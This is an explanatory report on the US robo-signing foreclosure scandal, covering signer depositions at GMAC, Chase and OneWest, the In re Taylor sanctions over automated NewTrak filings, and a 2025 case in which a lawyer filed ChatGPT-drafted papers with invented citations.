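# The robo-signing foreclosure scandal and human sign-off over automated decisions

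## How a foreclosure was meant to be checked by a person

Robo-signing is the practice of signing large numbers of legal documents without reading them or knowing whether they are true. It became a national scandal in the United States in fall 2010, after employees and contractors of the largest mortgage companies testified that they had signed thousands of foreclosure papers, some of them backdated, while claiming knowledge they did not have. The companies under suspicion handled $6.4 trillion in mortgages, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Examining the Consequences of Mortgage Irregularities for Financial Stability and Foreclosure Mitigation* (2010). Several of them, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, paused foreclosure sales while they reviewed their procedures.

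### Owners, servicers and courts

A mortgage loan involves two documents. The promissory note is the borrower's promise to repay. The security instrument, called a mortgage or a deed of trust depending on the state, lets the lender have the house sold if the borrower breaks that promise. Traditionally, one bank made the loan and collected payments on it for thirty years. By 2010, lenders had sold most of their loans into pools held by trusts, which issued bonds against them. Levitin (2010) told a House subcommittee in *Robo-Singing, Chain of Title, Loss Mitigation, and Other Issues in Mortgage Servicing* that about 60 percent of outstanding home-loan debt was in such pools.

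A trust of this kind has no staff, so it needs a servicer, the company that bills borrowers, collects their payments and forecloses when they default. The servicer also keeps the official record of what each borrower has paid and owes, as Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo pointed out in Senate testimony (Tarullo (2010)). Hardly anyone checked that record. The trustee, a bank that acts for the investors, could rely on the servicer's reports and had little duty to analyze them, and the investors saw only how each loan ended.

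State law governs foreclosure, but in every state the foreclosing party must establish that a valid mortgage exists between the borrower and the mortgage holder and that the borrower is in default. In about 23 "judicial" states, a court reviews the case before the house is auctioned. In the others, a clause in the deed of trust usually allows a sale without a judge after set notices and waiting periods, and a homeowner who objects has to sue to stop it, often posting a bond. In every state, a bankruptcy filing freezes any foreclosure, and the servicer must ask the bankruptcy judge for permission to continue.

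Levitin observes that mortgages cost more in states where foreclosures go through a court. He argues that borrowers there have therefore paid for the extra procedure, so a servicer that skips it is breaking the contract. His argument is relevant to the industry's later defense that the faults were technical.

### One affidavit, three people

Courts handle most of these cases on paper. A judge can grant summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial, when no material fact is in real dispute. Affidavits, which are written statements sworn to be true, then replace live witnesses. The usual one in a foreclosure is the affidavit of indebtedness, in which the signer names the owner of the loan, states that the borrower has defaulted, and lists the principal, interest, late charges and fees due.

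If the homeowner does not answer, that affidavit is the only evidence the judge has. Cox (2010) made this the center of his testimony to Congress in *Foreclosed Justice*. Thomas Cox had foreclosed for banks in Maine for years before he came out of retirement to defend homeowners without pay. He estimated that fewer than 6 percent of the Maine homeowners who needed a lawyer could get one. Levitin reports that in most cases only the lender's attorney appears, and that a judge may dispose of dozens or hundreds of foreclosures in one sitting. Reading the affidavits more closely would have caught little, because a wrong figure looks the same as a correct one and courts have no means of auditing a servicer's books.

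When someone contested a foreclosure, the servicer's papers often failed. Cox estimated that Maine courts denied more than 75 percent of servicers' summary judgment motions in cases fought by his network and the state's legal aid organization. This is an advocate's estimate about a selected group of cases, and a servicer can lose a motion even when the borrower really is in default. Still, it suggests that the outcome depended heavily on whether anyone examined the papers.

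The law therefore relied on the people who produced the affidavit. The signer had the heaviest duty and needed personal knowledge of the facts, though nobody expected a bank employee to remember a borrower's checks arriving. Levitin's minimum is that the signer open the loan's payment history in the servicer's system and compare it with what the complaint alleges. Cox sets a higher standard, requiring a witness who could vouch for the records themselves at trial. The difference matters because comparing an affidavit with the database it came from will catch copying errors but not mistakes in the database.

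According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* (2010), a notary certifies that the signer of an affidavit is who she says she is and signed when she said she did, and most states require the notary and signer to be in the same room. If the document is sworn, somebody also has to administer the oath. These steps don't check whether the affidavit is accurate, but they tie a named person to the statement, so that a court knows whom to hold responsible if it is false.

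Cox thinks a lawyer should not file an affidavit without knowing who the witness is and how that person's job gives them the knowledge they claim, just as no competent lawyer would call a stranger to the stand. For anything a lawyer files in federal court, Rule 9011 in bankruptcy cases and the similar Rule 11 in other civil cases also require a reasonable inquiry into whether the factual claims have evidence behind them. A lawyer acting in good faith can still break the rule, because the test is whether the conduct was objectively reasonable.

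### From missed payment to judgment

A signer, a notary, a lawyer and a judge were each supposed to serve as a check before a database entry led to the loss of a house. But cases reached them through a production line of clerical labor and ordinary workflow software, with no artificial intelligence involved.

The process started in the servicer's computer. The law firm Duane Morris, summarizing a court's findings about the system that Wells Fargo and other companies used, reports that the program handled billing, added charges, ordered property inspections and sent demand letters. The program's internal logic, rather than an account officer, determined what to do and when. Mistakes at this stage, such as crediting a payment wrongly or billing a borrower for insurance the servicer had no right to impose, inflated the balance, and Levitin notes that this alone could put a homeowner into default.

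The next step was referral to a law firm. Many servicers picked from lists of firms that investors had already approved, and some left the supervision of those firms to an outside company. The best known was Lender Processing Services (LPS), whose software passed data and instructions between servicers and their lawyers. In *In re Taylor*, Circuit Judge Fuentes (2011) recounted that HSBC used an LPS system, NewTrak, which selected the firm and issued its instructions without direct human involvement. Cox says that most of the major servicers required their lawyers to communicate only by computer, and discouraged or banned telephone calls.

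People took over again at the law firm, where a paralegal or clerk usually put the supplied figures into a standard form. In one GMAC Mortgage affidavit that Cox examined, the firm had left the witness's name blank when it drafted the text, so the lawyer could not have known who was going to swear to it. At Chase Home Finance, part of JPMorgan Chase, outside lawyers also drafted the affidavit, but the servicer's own staff filled in the numbers.

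The next step, signing, was the most important legally, and it remained entirely manual. The signer generally worked for the servicer, and sometimes for a vendor. At GMAC, Jeffrey Stephan signed up to 10,000 documents a month, which Levitin calculates as roughly one a minute through a 40-hour week.

Federal bank examiners later visited 14 servicers that together handled more than two-thirds of the market. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) reports that signers often had not checked the documents themselves and lacked the personal knowledge they claimed. Notaries at most of the 14 servicers also broke state rules, and some papers recorded oaths that nobody had administered. The examiners relied mainly on staff interviews and the servicers' own self-assessments. This evidence is a weak measure of how often these failings occurred,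 but companies have little reason to invent failings of their own.

The law firm filed the finished affidavit and a judge ruled on it. The lawyer relied on the client's data, the signer on the lawyer's draft, the notary on the signature, and the judge on the oath, so each could reasonably suppose that someone else had compared the document with the facts.

### Volume and money

The number of foreclosures that servicers began each year nearly tripled, from about 1 million in 2006, when house prices peaked, to 2.8 million in 2009, according to figures Tarullo gave the Senate. Servicers began another 2 million in the first three quarters of 2010, and the Federal Reserve then expected about 2.5 million filings in 2011 and 2.4 million in 2012. At the end of 2010, 2.4 million of the country's roughly 54 million first mortgages were in foreclosure. Five companies serviced 60 percent of the market,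 and a single servicer might start anywhere from 100 to more than 25,000 foreclosures in a month. The examiners commonly found too few people assigned to review, sign and notarize the papers.

Volume cannot be the whole explanation, because Cox traced the same kind of affidavit at GMAC back to 2004, when house prices were still rising and foreclosures were comparatively rare. The way the industry paid for the work explains more.

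A servicer's main income was a flat annual fee of 0.25 to 0.5 percent of the loan balance, or $500 to $1,000 on a $200,000 loan, however much work it required. Servicers also kept late fees, similar charges, and the interest they earned on borrowers' payments before passing the money on. Such a business makes money by processing healthy loans in bulk with as few staff as possible, and Levitin argues that this left servicers unprepared for the defaults that began in 2007.

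Default changed the servicer's financial incentives, but no part of its pay rewarded careful, accurate review. The servicer had to advance the borrower's missed payments to the investors and got the money back later without interest, so a slow foreclosure tied up its cash. It could recover legal fees and other outside expenses from the sale of the house, but not its own payroll, so it bore the full cost of any hour an employee spent checking a file. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages, also set foreclosure timetables and fined servicers that missed them. Late fees gave servicers some reason to delay, since they kept accruing while a loan was in default, and Levitin cites one servicer that investors' analysts found to be unusually slow.

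Servicers paid their lawyers a flat fee per case, so each extra hour on a file lowered what the firm earned from it. According to Cox, servicers also graded law firms on how fast they moved cases through the courts and gave the fastest ones substantial bonuses. Cox litigated against these companies, but the bank examiners' account fits his. Where servicers monitored their law firms at all, they often checked things like responsiveness, timeliness and liability insurance, and not whether the documents were right.

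### Nominal sign-off

This arrangement produced nominal sign-off, an approval recorded as a person's judgment although the person did not, or could not, make one. The definition includes "could not" because even a willing signer may be unable to judge. A conscientious signer may have only a minute per document, for example, or a lawyer may have no access to the underlying account.

Nominal sign-off is easy to confuse with delegation, which is legitimate and which every large organization needs. Beth Cottrell, an operations supervisor at Chase Home Finance, testified that she and seven other managers signed about 18,000 documents a month. Her staff entered the figures and brought her any doubts, and she looked up those loans herself. This is quite a defensible way to run an office, but the signer of a foreclosure affidavit swears that she knows the facts, and Cottrell mostly knew only that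 her staff had raised no doubts. Swearing instead that her staff had checked the file and raised no concern would have been honest delegation. It would probably also have been useless in court, because a witness who repeats what others told her is offering hearsay.

Lawyers have more room to rely on information from others, since they are not witnesses. The appeals court in the Taylor case accepted that they "constantly and appropriately rely on information provided by their clients," including computerized records, as quoted in Bernstein Law's *Stay Out of the Line of Fire with Accurate Filings*. But the court also set limits, which Justia's *In re Taylor* (2011) reproduces. A lawyer has not made a reasonable inquiry if she systematically takes no responsibility for getting adequate information, asserts things only because they are part of the form, and ignores obvious signs that her information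 may be wrong. This description of one lawyer's conduct would also fit many affidavit signers.

A careless review is different from a nominal sign-off. A reviewer who opens the file, compares the figures and overlooks a bogus late fee has still made a judgment, though a bad one. Outcomes don't distinguish the two, because a careless reviewer can pass a false document and a nominal signer can approve an accurate one. A useful test is whether anything in the file could have led the person to refuse, which is impossible if they never open it.

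The typical robo-signed affidavit carried the real signature of a real employee, and its figures may well have been correct, but the employee falsely claimed to know them. This differs from forgery, in which someone signs another person's name without authority. The legal importance of the false claim was disputed from the start. The Congressional Research Service noted that a servicer could often replace a defective affidavit with a proper one. It added that criminal fraud requires a material misstatement and an intent to defraud, and that a signer who believed the figures might not have had that intent. Levitin called the same conduct a fraud on the court, whether or not the borrower owed the money. Both thought the signers might have committed perjury.

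## GMAC Mortgage: one employee signing up to 10,000 documents a month

Jeffrey Stephan led the document execution team in GMAC Mortgage's foreclosure department in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania. Lawyers questioned him under oath three times within six months, and in two of those depositions he described step by step how a large servicer produced sworn documents. Palm Beach County Circuit Court's *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009) records his testimony in a Florida case on December 10, 2009. In Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Thomas Cox questioned him on June 7, 2010, about an affidavit he had signed against a Maine homeowner, Nicolle Bradbury.

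The Maine transcript has gaps because a lawyer for GMAC and Fannie Mae kept instructing Stephan not to say how his team prepared documents, claiming attorney-client privilege. Cox filled some of the gaps by reading Stephan's Florida answers back to him and asking whether they were correct.

### From upload to courier

Stephan had worked in collections and foreclosures since 1992. He joined GMAC in 2004 and took over the team in 2008. By June 2010 it had 14 other members, but only Stephan could sign documents, as a "limited signing officer" of GMAC. He also signed as a vice president of Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems (MERS), a company that lenders name as the mortgage holder in public land records so that they can sell loans without recording each sale. GMAC's legal department had given him the MERS title along with the job. MERS neither trained nor paid him, and he never looked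 at its records.

Someone at an outside law firm drafted each affidavit, entered the figures and uploaded it to the "signature required" queue in the LPS system. Some of Stephan's staff printed the affidavits, and others filled in the remaining blanks and stamped his name and title, which appear four times on the Bradbury affidavit. Each employee brought a folder of affidavits to his cubicle, and he signed them and handed them back. Someone then took them to one of about six notaries in the department, sent the notarized affidavits to the law firm by Federal Express and closed the request in the LPS system.

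No notary watched Stephan sign. In December he said he delivered the papers to the notary himself and waited for them, and in June he said his staff did this. He also said in December that notaries commonly notarized a document the day after he signed it, which is hard to reconcile with his waiting for the papers. One mortgage assignment in the Florida case certifies that he personally appeared before the notary on March 4, 2009. When Stephan tried to read his own handwritten date, he first thought it was March 5, then decided it had to be March 3 because the notary had acted on the 4th.

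Stephan trained for the job for three days by sitting beside another team leader, who had no manual or other written material to give him. He called the training a rehash of a computer system he already knew. Nobody had trained him in how courts use summary judgment, although he understood that judges received his affidavits and relied on them. He had never had quality-assurance training, and GMAC was not giving his department any. The notaries logged what they notarized, but he kept no log of what he signed, and he did not remember signing the Bradbury affidavit.

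His pay did not depend on how many documents he or his department handled. He said he believed that his way of signing followed GMAC's policies. An employee under questioning has good reason to say so, but the company had also given him little reason to think he was doing the job badly. In the Palm Beach County deposition, he said that the law firms contacted him directly only when a document was late.

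Federal inspectors also blamed the company. Buck (2012) reported to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* that Ally (GMAC until 2010) lacked effective control over its foreclosures. The review is not independent evidence of Stephan's methods, because Ally refused to let the inspectors interview its staff and they relied on the same two depositions. However, Ally did give them 15 foreclosure files from states where a court must approve the sale, and 10 contained affidavits that Stephan had signed.

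### What he looked at

Stephan told Cox in the Maine deposition that he checked the numbers on every summary judgment affidavit. He said he opened the loan in Fiserv, GMAC's servicing database, and compared the affidavit with the record for the borrower's name, principal balance, interest, late charges, escrow balance (money a servicer collects for taxes and insurance) and, if given, due date. He also said he made sure he had authority to sign for the company making the affidavit. He described doing all this "in general terms," without breaking the escrow down to the penny.

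Stephan read none of the other paragraphs, and he agreed that he did not know whether they were true. Affidavits usually came with exhibits, such as the promissory note and the mortgage, and stated that these were true copies. Neither Stephan nor anyone else in his department inspected the exhibits or checked that all of them were there. The Bradbury affidavit also stated that he had the loan's records in his "custody and control," but he only had a computer that displayed them. Other departments entered the data, and he had no control over the system.

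This account is more favorable than the term robo-signing suggests. If a balance on the page had differed from the balance on the screen, Stephan could have refused to sign. He therefore reviewed the figures, though hurriedly, but his sign-off on everything else in the document was nominal.

In his more damaging Florida testimony, Stephan agreed that he took documents at face value, on the understanding that his team had checked them. He also said that the team did not go into the system to verify anything. The Florida lawyer was asking about all the documents Stephan signed, while Cox was asking mainly about affidavits, so both accounts could be true. But he signed so many documents that it is hard to accept everything he told Cox.

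### Seventy-two seconds

In December 2009 Stephan put the volume at 10,000 documents a month, which he called a round number. By June 2010 it had fallen to between 6,000 and 8,000. He also told Cox that law firms were sending in about 400 new requests a day, which comes to about 8,000 over 20 working days.

At 400 documents per eight-hour day, Stephan had 72 seconds for each, assuming he took no breaks and spent no time on the second team he ran, which transferred loan files to other servicers.

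Cox then asked Stephan how long an affidavit took him. Stephan answered five to ten minutes, "off the top of my head." At that rate, all 400 documents would have taken him between 33 and 67 hours every day.

His figures could be consistent if most of the 400 requests were not affidavits. The requests also included deeds, mortgage assignments and other papers, and neither lawyer asked him for the proportions. If the other papers took him no time, he could have spent five minutes on every affidavit as long as affidavits made up no more than 24 percent of the requests, or ten minutes if they made up no more than 12 percent. Buck describes all 400 as affidavits, which would rule out this explanation, but Stephan did not say that.

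It seems more likely that he overestimated the time, since a practiced person might compare half a dozen numbers with a screen in one minute rather than five. But a minute is too short to also read several pages of text and the exhibits behind them, so even if Stephan did check every figure, as he said, the workload explains why he didn't read the rest.

### Who was relying on whom

Stephan depended on the law firms for everything he did not check. He said in the Palm Beach County deposition that GMAC was "relying on our attorney network" to ask for the correct information. The homeowners' lawyer, Christopher Immel, then asked about a mortgage assignment that one of those firms had drafted. Stephan agreed that the firm must have relied on GMAC's own business records.

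That exchange concerned an assignment, but the figures in affidavits were probably handled the same way. Stephan's first job at GMAC had included calculating the figures for judgments and giving the lawyers whatever information they needed. GMAC thus sent the numbers to a law firm, which returned them on its own form for a GMAC employee to confirm, and nobody involved had to look at anything outside this process.

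Suppose a clerk credits one borrower's $1,000 payment to another borrower's loan. Fiserv now shows the first borrower as behind. The law firm copies the inflated balance into an affidavit, and Stephan checks the affidavit against Fiserv. The two match, however long and carefully he checks, because both numbers come from the same mistaken entry. He could catch a digit the law firm had mistyped, or a balance that had changed since the firm looked it up. To discover the missing payment, he would need something from outside the database, such as the borrower's bank statement.

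Stephan also could not vouch for the database as a whole, which Cox thought a witness should be able to do. He had never worked in the unit that received payments. He told Cox that he did not know how payment data got into Fiserv or what GMAC did to keep it accurate.

Comparing the affidavit with the exhibits might have exposed errors that checking it against Fiserv would not, because a signed note or a mortgage assignment is evidence separate from the payment database.

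### The Bradbury affidavit

Stephan signed the Bradbury affidavit on August 5, 2009, when, by his own guess, he was signing even more documents than in December. The affidavit's four exhibits were the note, the mortgage, an assignment of both, and the letter demanding payment.

When the case reached Maine's highest court, Levy (2011), dissenting in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*, rejected in his first footnote GMAC's earlier argument that the affidavit's defects were merely procedural. The affidavit stated that true copies of the note and mortgage were attached, but it left out a loan modification agreement that had amended both. Anyone reading the exhibits would have mistaken the original terms for the current ones.

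The dates also conflicted. According to the affidavit, GMAC had assigned the mortgage to Fannie Mae on September 17, 2007. But GMAC entered into the modification as the mortgage holder on October 16, 2007. Levy reasoned that if the assignment date was right, GMAC had modified a mortgage that belonged to Fannie Mae, and the modification was ineffective. This put in doubt which terms Bradbury was bound by.

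To find the problem, someone reading the affidavit and its exhibits also had to know about the loan modification, which was not among them. Stephan testified that Fiserv showed loan modifications, so he probably had access to both conflicting records, the assignment in the folder and the modification on the screen. To notice the conflict, he would have had to read the assignment's date and ask how it fitted the loan's history. When Cox asked whether his affidavits ever mentioned modifications, Stephan said he did not know.

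In its first ruling, the trial court relied partly on Stephan's affidavit to hold Bradbury liable on the loan. It accepted what the affidavit said about the loan documents, which Stephan had not read, but found that the amount she owed, which he said he checked, was still open to dispute. After his deposition, the court withdrew the ruling and ordered Fannie Mae to pay Bradbury's costs of exposing the affidavit.

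In the Florida case, against a homeowner named Ann Neu, Stephan had sworn that the original promissory note was lost and that a true copy was attached to the complaint. Immel showed him the complaint as filed, with no note attached. Stephan had not looked for the note himself, which was the job of a team in Minnesota, and he said that comparing copies was "not in my position." Someone later found the original, which had endorsements (signatures transferring a note from one holder to the next) that an earlier copy in the court file lacked.

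In this case, a glance at the complaint would have been enough to stop the affidavit. The records also conflicted on who had invested in the loan. A MERS summary listed Ginnie Mae, a government corporation that guarantees mortgage bonds, while GMAC's written answers to the homeowners' questions listed Fannie Mae. Stephan could not explain the difference. He had signed the mortgage assignment for MERS without consulting any MERS records.

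### Signers at other companies

Stephan's way of working was not unusual, though his volume was. Three weeks before Cox questioned him, Beth Cottrell of Chase Home Finance described her work in Palm Beach County Circuit Court's *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell* (2010). Eight Chase managers signed 18,000 documents a month, an average of 2,250 each, which was roughly a third of what Stephan was signing by then.

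Chase was also stricter about notaries. Managers attended scheduled signing sessions, usually four at a time, at what Cottrell called a signing table. Two notaries heard them affirm at the start of the session and then watched them sign. If a notary or a signer noticed something wrong, the document went back to whoever had sent it, with a sticky note attached.

These precautions did not give Cottrell any knowledge of what she was swearing to. She signed the affidavit in that case without looking at the payment history, the note or the complaint, and without checking the figures. An employee named Karen Belcher had looked up the figures and entered them, and Belcher also notarized Cottrell's signature.

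Dustin Zacks, the homeowner's lawyer, asked Cottrell how she could claim personal knowledge of records she had never opened. "I have personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge," she answered. In her affidavit, Cottrell swore that Chase was entitled to enforce the note. The case file held two different versions of that note, one of them stamped void, and she learned this only on the morning of her deposition.

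She had also sworn to the law firm's fee of $1,200, which the firm had written into the affidavit. When Zacks asked how she knew about the fee, she said, "Only that it's here." Chase's staff checked the law firm's figure for a late charge, $287.52, against a Chase screen. But the firm could have read that figure from Chase's own systems, so the check may have been circular, as it was with GMAC's figures.

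Even so, the figures in Chase's affidavits were probably more reliable than GMAC's, because Cottrell's staff looked the numbers up and Stephan's did not. The main fault at Chase was that the wrong person swore to the work. Belcher could have truthfully said where she found each number, though she might have known no more than Stephan did about how it got into the system.

Erica Johnson-Seck, a vice president of OneWest Bank, spent the least time on each document. OneWest had bought the assets of the failed lender IndyMac in March 2009. In Palm Beach County Circuit Court's *The Deposition of Erica A. Johnson-Seck* (2009), she accepted an estimate of 750 documents a week and said that signing took her perhaps ten minutes a day. Over a five-day week, that is 150 documents a day, or four seconds each, though her own figure was "not more than 30 seconds." She had shortened her signature to the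 letter E. She signed with no notary in the room and did not read the documents, paying most attention to the notary's clause and the name of the company she was signing for.

Some of this load came from a change meant to make IndyMac's own officers responsible for what was signed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had taken over the bank when it failed, objected to an outside vendor signing certain documents for it. The bank brought the signing in-house and then lost some of the vice presidents who could do it, which left each remaining officer with more to sign.

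LPS staff checked each OneWest document, and the bank then rechecked the figures. OneWest had once rechecked every affidavit of debt, but by July 2009 it was sampling 10 percent because it had found few errors. A low error rate is a good reason to sample if the check can detect the errors that matter. Johnson-Seck said OneWest usually sent its figures electronically to the law firms, which put them into the affidavits. If the recheck compared those affidavits with OneWest's own data, as seems likely, the low error rate showed mainly that the firms were copying accurately.

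At Wells Fargo, Herman John Kennerty signed fewer documents than the others. According to the news organization ProPublica, he testified in May 2010 that he checked only the dates.

These witnesses all came to light because a homeowner's lawyer wanted to question the signer, so their testimony cannot show how common the practice was across the industry. HUD's inspectors instead reviewed the five largest servicers of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration: Ally, Bank of America, CitiMortgage, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. Anderson (2012), in *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews*, reported that all five had engaged in improper foreclosure practices.

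## HSBC's lawyers: signing court filings generated from a database

The people who signed affidavits at GMAC and Chase worked for the servicer. The lawyers who filed those affidavits were outside professionals with their own duty to make a reasonable inquiry into the facts before presenting them to a judge. The bankruptcy of Niles and Angela Taylor, a couple from suburban Philadelphia, raised the question of how much inquiry a lawyer must make when the information comes from a computer system. Fuentes (2011) answered it in *In Re Taylor* for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania.

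### A dispute over flood insurance

The Taylors filed for bankruptcy in September 2007 under Chapter 13, which lets people keep a house if they catch up on missed mortgage payments over time and stay current on new ones. HSBC, which held their mortgage, believed the house was in a flood zone, so it bought flood insurance and added the cost, about $180 a month, to their bill. The Taylors disputed the charge, which they eventually got reversed, and kept making their regular payment without it. HSBC treated each payment as partial, so in its records they fell further behind every month.

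The law firm Moss Codilis filed HSBC's proof of claim, the document in which a creditor tells the bankruptcy court what the debtor owes. The firm took the information from HSBC's servicing database, and nobody at HSBC reviewed the result. The claim gave the wrong monthly payment, came with the wrong promissory note and undervalued the house by about $100,000. The Moss lawyer whose electronic signature was on the claim testified that he reviewed only a 10 percent sample of the claims that went out under his name, and this one was not in the sample, according to a bankruptcy law blog post (Sather, 2009).

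In January 2008 HSBC asked the court to lift the bankruptcy freeze so it could foreclose. NewTrak, the LPS system, automatically assigned this job to the Udren Law Firm in New Jersey. It gave the firm the loan number, the Taylors' name and address, the payment amounts, the late fees and the amounts past due, but none of the correspondence about flood insurance.

The Udren firm had ten lawyers and 130 paralegals and processors. Employees who were not lawyers drafted the motion from the NewTrak data. Lorraine Doyle, a lawyer with 27 years' experience, managed the bankruptcy department. She compared the draft with printouts of the NewTrak screens, without opening NewTrak herself, and filed it.

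The motion stated that the Taylors were $4,367 behind, almost exactly three full payments at the $1,455 a month HSBC claimed. But the disagreement was over three months of insurance, or $540 at most. The motion subtracted a "suspense balance" of $1,040 from the total without explaining it or mentioning the insurance. The Taylors' bill for the motion was $800.

Doyle also told the court that the Taylors had little or no equity in the house, meaning it was worth hardly more than they owed on it. NewTrak had given her no information about their equity. She later admitted that the statement was part of the standard form and that she had not checked it.

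Like Jeffrey Stephan at GMAC, Doyle only compared a document with the data it came from, and that data did not include the insurance dispute.

### Warnings from the other side

The Taylors supplied the missing information themselves. In February they gave the court copies of six checks, four of which HSBC had already cashed. In March they described the insurance dispute and pointed out that the proof of claim gave the wrong monthly payment. Doyle replied that all the figures in the proof of claim were accurate. But her own motion had given a different monthly payment, so at least one of the two filings was wrong.

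The firm had also sent the Taylors a list of statements to admit or deny, including that they had made no payments from November to January. Under the court's rules, anyone who fails to answer such a list within 30 days admits everything on it. The Taylors' lawyer never answered, because she wrongly thought her response to the motion was enough. At a hearing in May 2008, a junior Udren lawyer named Fitzgibbon asked Judge Diane Weiss Sigmund to rule for HSBC based on those admissions, although he already had proof they were false. Sigmund refused, telling him, "Somebody sends it to you that sent it from somebody else."

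She ordered the firm to get a full payment history from HSBC. In June Fitzgibbon reported that he had asked for one repeatedly through NewTrak without success, and that he could not contact HSBC, his own client, directly.

He was wrong about the rules. Sather reports that the firm's contract with LPS allowed it to contact a client whenever it thought this necessary. But he had described the practice correctly. The appeals court found that such contact was possible but discouraged. HSBC had authorized the firm only to ask for a postponement, settle on terms that gave the Taylors at most six months to catch up, or press the motion, not to withdraw it if it was mistaken. After Sigmund ordered everyone to appear and explain themselves, HSBC hired new lawyers, who met with the other side and resolved the disputed claim in an hour.

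Sigmund nevertheless held four hearings on how NewTrak worked. In 2009 she published a 58-page opinion, partly to educate other judges, and imposed sanctions on Doyle, the firm, its owner Mark Udren, and HSBC.

### When a lawyer may rely on a client

The appeals court's standard was not especially demanding. Fuentes wrote that a lawyer need not assume a client is dishonest or grossly incompetent. Relying on a client is usually reasonable if the information looks plausible and the client's own records seem to confirm it.

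Doyle fell short even of this, mainly because she had never asked HSBC anything. A lawyer has to work out which facts a filing depends on and request them, rather than rely on whatever the client has programmed a system to send. A motion about missed payments depends on whether the borrowers missed them, and why. Fuentes presumed that HSBC, if asked, would have mentioned the insurance dispute, and Doyle could then have told the court about it or advised HSBC not to file. HSBC might not have mentioned it, but the speed of the later settlement suggests that the information was easy to find.

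Doyle could also see that the data was incomplete, because her motion made a claim about equity that nothing on the NewTrak printouts supported. She did not have to believe the Taylors, but the court thought that any reasonable lawyer would have gone back to the client after the checks and the Taylors' objection arrived. She was under no great time pressure, and the case was simple. Her firm had filed three substantive papers, six pages in all, and Sigmund found problems in every one.

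Doyle relied on a vendor's computer system, NewTrak, and only indirectly on HSBC. She did not know where NewTrak's data came from, could not check it against the original documents and, in effect, could not question HSBC about it. Fuentes concluded that Doyle had "essentially abdicated her professional judgment to a black box." NewTrak was a black box to her because nobody at her firm seems to have understood it and she saw only the few items it sent her.

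Fuentes expected the lawyer to question the client before filing anything, but Sigmund had suggested that a lawyer could take over from the software later. She accepted that lenders could use automation and cheap labor for routine cases, many of them uncontested. Once a homeowner objects, however, she said a lawyer must "cease processing files and act like a lawyer." This rule is economical, but it relies on the homeowner to trigger the review, and a homeowner without a lawyer may never object.

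### Who answers for the error

The appeals court's broadest objection was that the arrangement let everyone disclaim responsibility. HSBC had handed its data to LPS, LPS regarded itself as a mere conduit for information, and the lawyers said they had relied on NewTrak. If all these excuses were valid, nobody would answer for a false statement to a court. Fuentes therefore held the lawyers responsible, because they had certified the statements.

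The advantage of this solution is that a court does not need to find out where an error began. It was never clear, for example, whether the mistakes in the proof of claim came from HSBC's database or from Moss Codilis. The drawback is that the people who sign have the least control over the data, while those who design the system may escape sanctions. Sigmund did not sanction LPS, because she found that it had not dictated how the firm handled the case. (In 2011 a Louisiana bankruptcy judge did sanction LPS, over "sham" affidavits in another case.) The appeals court upheld the sanctions on the Udren firm for putting speed and volume first, but it cleared Udren himself, whose only connection to the case was owning the firm.

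### The case against the sanctions

A federal district judge had reversed all the sanctions in February 2010, and Sather (2010), in *District Court Reverses Sanctions Ruling in Legal Technology Case*, quotes his reasoning at length. The judge thought the Taylors' lawyer was at least equally to blame, since a proper answer to the list of admissions, or a timely request for an accounting, would have alerted the firm to the dispute. Her work was poor, and she was eventually sanctioned and taken off the case. But her mistakes cannot excuse the motion, because Doyle filed it before the Taylors' lawyer had responded to anything.

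The district judge had a better argument when he wrote that Sigmund had punished one firm to "send a message" about a whole industry. She had said at a hearing that lawyers stood before her "week after week" unable to get loan histories, and the record did not show that the other lawyers came from the Udren firm. She had also told Fitzgibbon in May that she was "cutting them a break" over the motion. Fuentes answered that Sigmund had made individual findings against these lawyers, and that a judge may choose sanctions to deter others. That is a good answer on the law, but Doyle was still working in much the same way as many of her competitors.

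The firm argued that its statements were "literally true," presumably because a payment that is $180 short is not a full payment. Some of them, including the one about equity, were false. Fuentes held that even a literally accurate statement breaks the rule if it foreseeably misleads the court. A judge who read that the Taylors had failed to make their payments for three months would have thought they had paid nothing.

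Fuentes added that using databases, or even some automated communication with clients, is not unreasonable in itself. But the rule requires "more than a rubber-stamping of the results of an automated process" by someone who happens to be a lawyer.

### A training course and a letter

The penalties were mild. Doyle had to take eight credits of professional responsibility training, according to the appeals court (Sather says three), and help run a session for her colleagues on the rule and on how to escalate questions in NewTrak. HSBC had to send Sigmund's opinion to all its bankruptcy law firms, with a letter saying they could contact the bank directly. Nobody at the firm paid a fine. Even the US trustee's office, the Justice Department watchdog that fought to restore the sanctions, called them lenient, according to the Dow Jones report reposted in *Federal Appeals Court Reinstates Reversed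 Ruling Hammering Foreclosure Mill* (2011).

The letter was probably the most useful of these measures, because it corrected the belief that had stopped Fitzgibbon from calling his client. In *Reliance on Client's Automated Information System May Support Rule 9011 Liability*, Ramos (2011) similarly advised other bankruptcy lawyers to speak to the client, at least to make sure the information is not obviously wrong. But a lawyer on a flat fee would still lose money on every call.

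### Citations invented by AI

Judges now apply the same duty to lawyers who file papers written with AI. Language models sometimes produce fake court decisions with realistic names and citations, or fake quotations from real decisions. Doyle could not see HSBC's original records, but a lawyer can look up a citation and learn within minutes whether the case exists.

James Martin Paul, a Florida lawyer, did not check the citations in court filings that his paralegal drafted with ChatGPT. The filings were in eight related lawsuits that led to *ByoPlanet International, LLC v. Johansson* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Paul would "tweak" the drafts, and he assumed that the paralegal had checked the citations. After an opponent complained about the citations on April 25, 2025, Paul submitted seven more filings with invented cases or quotations,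 including one in response to the judge's order to explain the earlier ones. He blamed time pressure for one response, although he had filed it thirteen days early.

In July 2025 the judge dismissed the four cases before him, but the clients could refile them. He also ordered Paul to pay his opponents' fees for dealing with the inventions, and referred him to the Florida Bar. Paul had used AI to write complaints as well, and could not assure the judge that the facts alleged in them were real. That helps explain the dismissal, which may seem hard on the clients. The judge added that even if AI one day writes a flawless brief, it "will only have meaning because the signature at the bottom does."

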